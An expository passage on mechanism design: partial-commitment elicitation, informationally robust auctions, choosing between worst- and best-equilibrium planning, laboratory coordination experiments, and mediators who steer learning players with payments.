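Sometimes the players have the information. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) studies a principal who wants her action to fit the state and an agent who knows the state but always prefers a higher action, like a borrower who wants a larger loan. The principal announces what she will do after each message and the probability χ that this plan will bind her. If the plan does not bind her, she reads the message and does what she thinks best.

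The principal can guarantee herself no more than she would get without communication, whether she cannot commit at all or can commit fully. With no commitment, the agent can send messages at random and the principal can ignore them. With full commitment, the agent will use more than one message only if her plan makes him indifferent between them, and he can then choose among them at random.

Partial commitment can force him to be informative. Suppose the state is 0 or 1, the agent's payoff equals the action, and χ is 1/2. The plan is to take action 0 after the message "low" and action 1 after "high". If the agent uses both messages, they must be equally good for him:

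½·0 + ½·a(low) = ½·1 + ½·a(high),

where a(low) and a(high) are the actions of a principal who is free to choose. So a(low) − a(high) = 1. Since actions lie between 0 and 1, she must take action 1 after "low" and action 0 after "high", which she will do only if she is certain of the state. The agent therefore says "low" when the state is 1 and "high" when it is 0. The labels are the wrong way round, but he reveals everything.

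This does not yet make the principal better off, because whenever the plan binds she takes exactly the wrong action. If her payoff is 1 minus the squared error and the two states are equally likely, she gets 1/2 on average. She could get 3/4 by ignoring the agent and always choosing the action 1/2.

To gain, the principal must let the plan bind almost always, so that a slight bias in it offsets what she does when free. She must also treat the two types differently while keeping the agent almost indifferent, which she can do with a lottery if he dislikes risk. Suppose he values an action a at √a, and χ is 0.99. After message A, the plan prescribes action 2/3 with probability 0.78 and action 0 otherwise. After message B, it prescribes action 0.42. The agent prefers the plan for B by about 0.01. He is indifferent overall only if a free principal would take action 1 after A and 0 after B, so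 again he has to reveal the state, this time by sending A when it is 1. The average action is then 0.52 in state 1 and 0.42 in state 0, and the principal gets about 0.76 instead of 0.75. As χ approaches 1, her payoff approaches 0.765, the most she could get under full commitment if the agent cooperated.

Iakovlev proves that the worst case can match the cooperative one in this way when there are two states and only one reporting strategy has the greatest effect on a free principal. With more states, the worst case is usually worse than the cooperative one, and under some conditions the best mechanism is a single yes-or-no question. In a numerical example with three types of insurance applicant, the insurer gets about 0.21 with no communication and 0.27 with full commitment and a cooperative applicant. She can secure 0.23 in the worst case by asking only whether the applicant is the safest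 type. Iakovlev suggests that an organisation that automates most of its decisions may want people to make a few of them, because applicants then have a reason to send informative reports.

These guarantees leave out pooling equilibria, in which the agent sends the same message in every state. In the example with the lottery, he could always send B. A free principal would learn nothing from that message, and if she would respond to an unexpected A with a low action, he has no reason to send A. The principal then gets about 0.744, which is less than she would get by ignoring him. Iakovlev acknowledges that none of these mechanisms can remove the pooling equilibrium, and cites experimental evidence that people tend to avoid pooling.

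With approximate equilibria, the guarantee fails even if pooling is excluded. Suppose the agent sends B almost always and A very rarely, whatever the state. He uses both messages, so this is not pooling, but the principal learns nothing from them. Sending A so rarely barely lowers his payoff, so for any ε above 0 this is an ε-equilibrium if A is rare enough. The agent can do the same under every mechanism of this kind. At any positive tolerance, the principal can therefore secure no more than her payoff with no communication, and V₀ is no higher.

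### Auctions when the seller doesn't know what the bidders know

A seller may know how likely each possible value of an item is, but not what the bidders know about it. *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms* (Brooks and Du, 2024) defines a mechanism's guarantee as its lowest performance across all equilibria and all information the players might have, given the designer's beliefs about the underlying values.

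Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, in *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, calculate how the seller's revenue depends on what the bidders know in a first-price auction with two bidders. The item is worth the same to both, and its value v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both bidders have the same information, both bid the expected value given that information, and the seller gets 1/2 on average. If one knows the value and the other knows nothing, she gets 1/3. In the worst case for her, each bidder has an independent signal, and the value equals the higher of the two. In equilibrium each bids a third of his signal, so the winning bid is v/3 and she gets 1/6 on average.

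To see why revenue can't be lower, let β(v) be the winning bid when the value is v. Low revenue is easiest to sustain when β rises with v and each bidder wins half the time. A bidder could decide to raise every bid below β(w) to β(w), for some value w. He would then win whenever v is below w, instead of half of those times. This is unprofitable only if

β(w) ≥ w/4 + (1/(2w)) ∫₀ʷ β(v) dv.

The smallest function that satisfies this for every w is β(w) = w/3, which gives an average revenue of 1/6, or about 0.167. If each bidder may miss an average gain of up to 0.01, the same calculation gives a bound of about 0.127.

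Information that is bad for one auction may not be bad for others. When the value is the higher of the two signals, even a bidder with the lowest possible signal expects the item to be worth 1/3. The seller could post a price of 1/3, which both bidders would accept, and earn twice as much as in the first-price auction. So she can't infer from the figure of 1/6 how much the best mechanism could guarantee.

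Brooks and Du consider only mechanisms that give each player some way to avoid a loss. They define the potential of an information structure as the most that any such mechanism can achieve in any of its equilibria when the players have that information. Whenever a mechanism and an information structure have an equilibrium together, the result in that equilibrium is at least the mechanism's guarantee and at most the information structure's potential. If the two numbers are equal, no other mechanism can have a higher guarantee, and no other information structure can have a lower potential. This is the same logic as linear-programming duality.

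Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017), in *Informationally Robust Optimal Auction Design*, construct such a pair for two buyers and an item with only two possible values. Brooks and Du (2021), in *Optimal Auction Design with Common Values*, extend this to any number of bidders and a wide range of value distributions. In their mechanism, a proportional auction, each bidder submits a number. The sum determines how much of the item the seller sells and the total payment, and each bidder's share of both is proportional to his number. (If the item can't be divided, the shares are probabilities of winning it.) With two bidders and the same uniform value as before, the proportional auction guarantees at least 56 per cent of the expected value, or about 0.28, compared with 0.167 for the first-price auction. Unlike the first-price auction, it can leave part of the item unsold when bids are low.

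In the matching worst case, the bidders' signals are independent and the expected value depends only on their sum, so the seller has no reason to favour one bidder over another. Many mechanisms earn her the same amount. One of them posts a price that even a bidder with the lowest signal would pay. No mechanism earns more than that price, which is also the proportional auction's guarantee.

As the number of bidders, N, grows, the guarantee approaches the item's expected value minus any production cost. The shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

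The model assumes that the bidders all understand how their information is related while the seller knows nothing about this, which raises the question of why she doesn't just ask them. Brooks and Du reply that the information structure only approximately describes how bidders behave, and that neither the bidders nor the seller could write it down in full. The proportional auction needs only one number from each bidder, and the seller can run it without a theory of what the bidders believe about one another.

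## When is it right to plan for the worst equilibrium rather than the best?

Planning for the worst equilibrium wastes money if the players would have found a better one anyway. In the project with two agents, the cheap contract pays bonuses of 2 each and leaves the principal 16 if both work and 4 if both shirk. The contract that rules out shirking leaves her 13.98. Suppose she thinks that under the cheap contract both will work with probability p and both will shirk otherwise. The cheap contract is then better on average if 16p + 4(1 − p) is above 13.98, which means p must be above about 83 per cent.

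This threshold depends on how much the principal must give up to protect herself against the worst equilibrium. In the ten-agent project worth 200, a principal who pays 20 in bonuses gets either 180 or almost nothing. If she can guarantee herself nearly 100 by making private offers, she should choose the cheap contract only if she thinks it has at least a 55 per cent chance of success. If her offers have to be public, she can guarantee herself only about 0.2, and a chance of about one in 10,000 is enough to justify the cheap contract.

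### The case for each standard

Zhang argues that the best equilibrium is fairly easy to bring about. The mediator can announce it, and no player gains by deviating if the others comply. It is also Pareto-optimal among the equilibria (no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for another), so at least some players will be glad to follow it. Where people trust the government or the media, each expects most others to comply and so complies too. In their work on computing the best mediator, Zhang and colleagues add that a convention of always playing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff makes players less likely to aim at different ones.

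A small budget can also be useful to an optimist. In Zhang's three-by-three game, paying the row player 1 at (0, 1) makes that profile an equilibrium and raises the best pure equilibrium's total from 4 to 102. A pessimist would see no point in the payment, because both old pure equilibria survive it.

The same game shows why an announcement might fail. Before any payment, the best equilibrium is (2, 2), where the row player earns 3 and the column player earns 1. The column player would earn 2 at (1, 1), so he has a reason to play 1 instead. If he does while the row player follows the announcement, both earn nothing. Pareto optimality rules out another equilibrium that everyone prefers, but one player may still prefer a different one.

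Even players who agree on which equilibrium is best may doubt that the others will play it. And if they learn by trial and error, they may not reach it. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Learning leads to the equilibrium that is worse for both hunters from three of the four starting points plotted, and to the better one only from the point close to it. Wrongly expecting the best equilibrium can lead to a much worse result, as it did for the leader who expected −2 and got −200.

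### Which equilibria do people reach?

The best-known evidence comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without communicating, and then learned the lowest effort in the group. In dollars, each earned

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

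Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Each student earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1, but a student who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. For a student who considers only these two efforts, 7 is the better choice if the chance that everyone else chooses it is at least one half. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the others must therefore have at least a 95 per cent chance of choosing 7.

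Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2011) report in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* that none of the seven groups ever had a minimum above 4. In two groups the minimum was 1 in all ten rounds. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes how first choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72 per cent of the students were choosing 1. Early payoffs could be even lower than in the worst equilibrium, because any effort above the group's minimum was wasted, so the worst equilibrium is a lower bound on payoffs only once play has settled.

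The experimenters then made effort free for some groups. In the first round 84 per cent of players chose 7, and by the fifth 96 per cent did. When the cost returned, choices fell again, even though these groups had just played the best outcome together. Within five rounds, 84 per cent of players were choosing 1.

Smaller groups did better. When the students played in fixed pairs with the original payoffs, 90 per cent reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend. In a related experiment, payoffs depended on the median effort of a group of nine, and nearly every group settled on the equilibrium set by its first median, which was neither the best nor the worst.

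These students had no mediator. With pairs of players, a simple announcement works very well. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit cite a 1992 experiment by van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio in which an arbiter told pairs to play the best of three equilibria, and 98 per cent did. In *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, Bangun, Chaudhuri and colleagues made the best equilibrium riskier than the alternative. Over 90 per cent of pairs reached it with an announcement, while most failed to reach it without one.

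Larger groups are harder to coordinate. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit recruited 210 students for a version of the effort game and gave some of them a sheet telling everyone to choose the highest effort. This worked in groups with fixed members if the experimenter also read the message aloud, so that everyone knew that everyone had heard it. In groups whose members changed every round, reading it aloud was not enough, and only a bonus for good coordination solved the problem. Letting players announce their own intentions may not be enough either. In an experiment by Blume and Ortmann, members of nine-person groups announced their intentions before each of eight rounds, and only one group in eight had every member choosing 7 throughout. *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games* (2005), by Seely, van Huyck and Battalio, also reports difficulty getting groups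 of four to follow an announcement of the efficient outcome.

### Do people obey private recommendations?

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested private advice in a game of Chicken. Two players earn 7 each if both give way and nothing if neither does. If only one gives way, that player earns 3 and the other earns 9. The players knew the probability of each pair of recommendations, but each saw only their own recommendation.

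| Recommendations | Earnings per player if both obey | Is obeying an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | Yes |
| Mixture of the two pure equilibria | 6 | Yes |
| Bad | 4.8 | Yes |
| Very good | 6.8 | No |

Players followed the good recommendations and the mixture more often than the other two. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow advice only if it forms a correlated equilibrium and pays more than the available Nash equilibria. This suggests that a bad mediator would struggle to bring about the worst correlated equilibrium, at least in a game this simple. But when players received no recommendations, their behaviour was close to the mixed equilibrium, the game's worst Nash equilibrium, in which each earns 5.4.

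Good advice doesn't always work fully either. In a similar experiment, described in Cason and Sharma's *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, players in the main version followed the recommendations about 80 per cent of the time and earned less than they would have if everyone had always followed them. Players were more willing to follow recommendations when playing against robots that always did, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Their reluctance therefore came from doubt about what other people would do, not from a dislike of unequal payoffs.

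### Is the worst equilibrium too unstable to matter?

Some bad equilibria are poor predictions because players would soon move away from them. The bad equilibrium in the congestion game with a ratio of 5/2 was one example, and the mixed equilibrium of the A/B game is another. Suppose a large crowd plays the A/B game in random pairs, and its members gradually switch to whichever action earns more. Everyone ends up choosing A if more than a third start with it, and B if fewer do. The crowd stays at the mixed equilibrium only if exactly a third start with A.

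Panageas and Piliouras therefore proposed an average-case measure, which weights each equilibrium by the fraction of starting points from which learning leads to it. If every starting share in the A/B game is equally likely, the average total is (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 2 = 10/3, or 83 per cent of the optimum, compared with a price of anarchy of 33 per cent. The average is a better forecast if the starting points are spread evenly, which isn't the case for a crowd that has chosen B for years and so starts at B.

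In the effort game, the best equilibrium is unstable. Crawford compares two versions of a simplified game with two effort levels. If players meet in random pairs, both equilibria are stable, and players move to the better one as long as more than half start there. If everyone in a large group plays together, one person lowering her effort makes low effort the better choice for everyone else, so the group reaches the better equilibrium only if everyone starts at it. Averaging over starting points would then give nearly the same forecast as assuming the worst equilibrium.

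Chandan and colleagues describe another measure, the price of stochastic anarchy, which compares the optimum with the worst outcome that minimises the potential function. Some learning rules with occasional random mistakes lead to such outcomes in the long run. When players have payoffs instead of costs, the corresponding outcomes maximise the potential. In the A/B game the potential is 2 when both choose A and 1 when both choose B, so the outcome used by this measure is the optimum.

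In van Huyck and colleagues' game, a potential is 0.20 times the lowest effort minus 0.10 times the sum of all efforts. If all n players choose effort e, it equals (0.20 − 0.10n)e. With 15 players this is −1.3e, which is highest at the lowest effort. With two players it is 0 for every e, so it doesn't favour any effort level. If effort is free, the potential is 0.20e, which is highest at e = 7. These predictions match the collapse in large groups, the drift in changing pairs and the success when effort was free. Fixed pairs did better than predicted, perhaps because partners who meet again have a reason to build trust. For the large groups, the potential predicts the worst equilibrium, which is worth 0.70/1.30, or 54 per cent, of the optimum.

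The potential is a less reliable guide to how much the designer needs to pay. With 15 players, it favours an effort of 7 only if the cost per unit of effort is below 1.33 cents, which suggests that a small bonus would do nothing. But Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit report that in experiments by Brandts and Cooper with firms of four workers, small bonuses improved coordination as much as large ones. A bonus may work partly by drawing everyone's attention to the same equilibrium. Goeree and Holt list several rival theories of equilibrium selection, including payoff dominance, risk dominance and models of noisy learning, so a designer has no single accepted rule for predicting the outcome.

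### Securing the worst case first

*Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) proposes a compromise for a designer who has a best guess about how people will behave but doesn't fully trust it. She first keeps only the policies with the highest worst-case payoff, then chooses the one among them that does best if her guess is right.

In their main example, a prosecutor decides what evidence to show a judge. The defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, and guilty of a misdemeanour or a felony with probability 1/4 each. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 2/3. Suppose she gives 2 years if she is sure the crime was a misdemeanour, and 10 if a felony is at least as likely. In between, the sentence rises in proportion to the probability of a felony. The prosecutor wants the longest sentence on average and guesses that the judge will hear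 no other evidence. In the worst case, a hostile witness then reveals whatever would reduce the sentence most.

| Policy | Average sentence if the guess is right | Average sentence in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Clear half of the innocent, and call everyone else "guilty" | 7.5 | 0 |
| Reveal everything | 3 | 3 |
| Reveal who is innocent, but not which crime the guilty committed | 5 | 3 |

The first policy is best if the guess is right, but it leaves the probability of guilt at exactly 2/3. If the witness identifies a few of the felons, the probability for everyone else falls just below 2/3 and the judge acquits them. Revealing everything avoids this. The third policy has the same worst case as revealing everything, since the witness can do no more harm than reveal which crime was committed, and it does better if no witness appears. Dworczak and Pavan's rule therefore selects the third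 policy.

The rule also applies when a public message has several receivers. The designer can require the best possible result in the worst equilibrium, then choose among the remaining policies by assuming a more favourable one. The same approach would settle a case that the worst-equilibrium standard leaves open. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator's contract improves the best equilibrium but not the worst, which gives a designer who uses the two-step rule a reason to offer it that a pure pessimist lacks.

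The two-step rule also has a drawback: it puts even a tiny gain in the worst case ahead of a large gain in the likely one. Where improving the price of anarchy worsens the price of stability, the rule always selects the best price of anarchy. It also fails to select a mechanism when the best worst-case value can be approached but not reached, as with the two agents' bonuses. A designer could handle both problems by accepting any mechanism whose worst case is within a chosen distance of that value.

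Alternatively, she could maximise a weighted average of the two cases. Dworczak and Pavan show that, under fairly mild conditions, this leads to the same choices as their rule once the weight on the worst case is large enough. Between the first and third policies, the prosecutor would prefer the third if that weight were about 45 per cent or more.

### Can a mediator steer players to the equilibrium she wants?

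A mediator who can make payments over many rounds has another option. Zhang and colleagues study players who learn as they go, and assume only that the players' average regret shrinks to zero. The mediator knows an upper limit on the players' regret.

In the A/B game, the promise of 2 makes choosing A better by at least 1 whatever the other player does. If each player's regret averages at most r per round, each chooses B in at most a fraction r of the rounds. The mediator owes a player money only when the other player chooses B, so the mediator pays each player at most 2r per round on average. If r is 1/√T after T rounds, then after 10,000 rounds each player has chosen B at most 1 per cent of the time, and the average payment to each is at most 0.02 per round.

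If a target equilibrium leaves a player indifferent, this kind of promise may not break the tie. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues add a small reward α for playing the target action, and pay 1 more if someone else departs from the target, so the target action is better by at least α. Each player then departs from the target at most a fraction r/α of the time, and the average payment to each is at most α + nr/α, where n is the number of players. A large α keeps players close to the target but costs more. Setting α near √r balances departures against payments, and both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4) if r falls like 1/√T.

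If the payment rule stays the same and each player's regret is at most r, the players' average play is an r-coarse correlated equilibrium of the game with payments. The argument holds for all such equilibria, including the worst, so nobody has to assume that players will reach a good one. If the target is obedience to private recommendations, the payments also remove the equilibrium in Aumann's game where both players do the opposite of what they are told.

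The average payment per round can fall to zero, but the total must grow without limit. Suppose the mediator has only 1,000 to spend on the A/B game. Two stubborn players could both choose B whenever that is an equilibrium of the game with payments. When it isn't, the mediator must be offering one of them more than 1 to choose A alone, and that player can switch and collect the payment. This can happen fewer than 1,000 times. After that, both players can choose B forever, and their average regret still falls to zero.

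What the mediator can see also matters. In a game with several moves, she may observe only the moves players make, not those they would have made at points the game didn't reach. Zhang and colleagues construct stag hunts where a hunter can be rewarded for switching to the stag, but not paid once everyone hunts it, only through a payment at a point the game rarely reaches. That payment must be large enough to make up for its rarity, so no fixed limit on payments per round works for every game. If the limit can grow with T, steering is possible again.

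Payments alone may fail if the target is a mixed equilibrium. Suppose two players earn 1 each if they match and −1 each if they don't, and the mediator wants their total to be as low as possible. The mixed equilibrium is the best one for her, but if the players prefer pure equilibria whenever the game with payments has one, they can avoid the mixed equilibrium unless she keeps paying a substantial amount. Private recommendations solve this problem because obeying them can be a pure equilibrium.

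A mediator may not know the players' payoffs. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, show how she can learn them from the outcomes. She pays everyone except one player to follow a fixed plan, then offers that player a bonus for a particular action. He usually takes the action if the bonus roughly makes up for the payoff he loses by taking it, and usually refuses if the bonus is too small. By repeating this with different bonuses, she can learn the payoff difference to within δ in about 1/δ² rounds. She then computes the best equilibrium for her goal and steers the players towards it. This answers a question that Zhang and colleagues had left open.

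The table shows how fast the average payment and the distance from the target shrink, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the game.

| What the mediator knows | What she observes | Average payment | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and target | Full strategies | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) |
| Payoffs and target | Only the moves made | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) |
| Payoffs, but not the best equilibrium | Full strategies | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) |
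| Only the rules and her own goal | Only the moves made | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) |

These rates can be slow. After 100 million rounds, T^(−1/8) is still 0.1, a tenth of the payoff scale. Yorulmaz and Başar also assume that players learn separately for each kind of round the mediator announces. That assumption fails if a person carries habits from one phase to the next. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) proves that in some games, a mediator who controls information can't steer players to her target with payments that vanish on average, and has to keep paying a constant amount.

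Players who meet only once have no time to learn, so the mediator's promise alone has to persuade them. In the effort game, she could promise anyone who chooses 7 a refund of 10 cents for each unit by which 7 exceeds the group's minimum, plus 5 cents if the minimum is below 7. Choosing 7 would then earn a player at least 5 cents more than any other choice, whatever the others did, and the mediator would pay nothing if everyone chose 7. To make this work with 15 players, she must know their payoffs, convince them that she can pay up to $9.10, and see each person's effort, because she can't tell whom to pay from the group's minimum alone.
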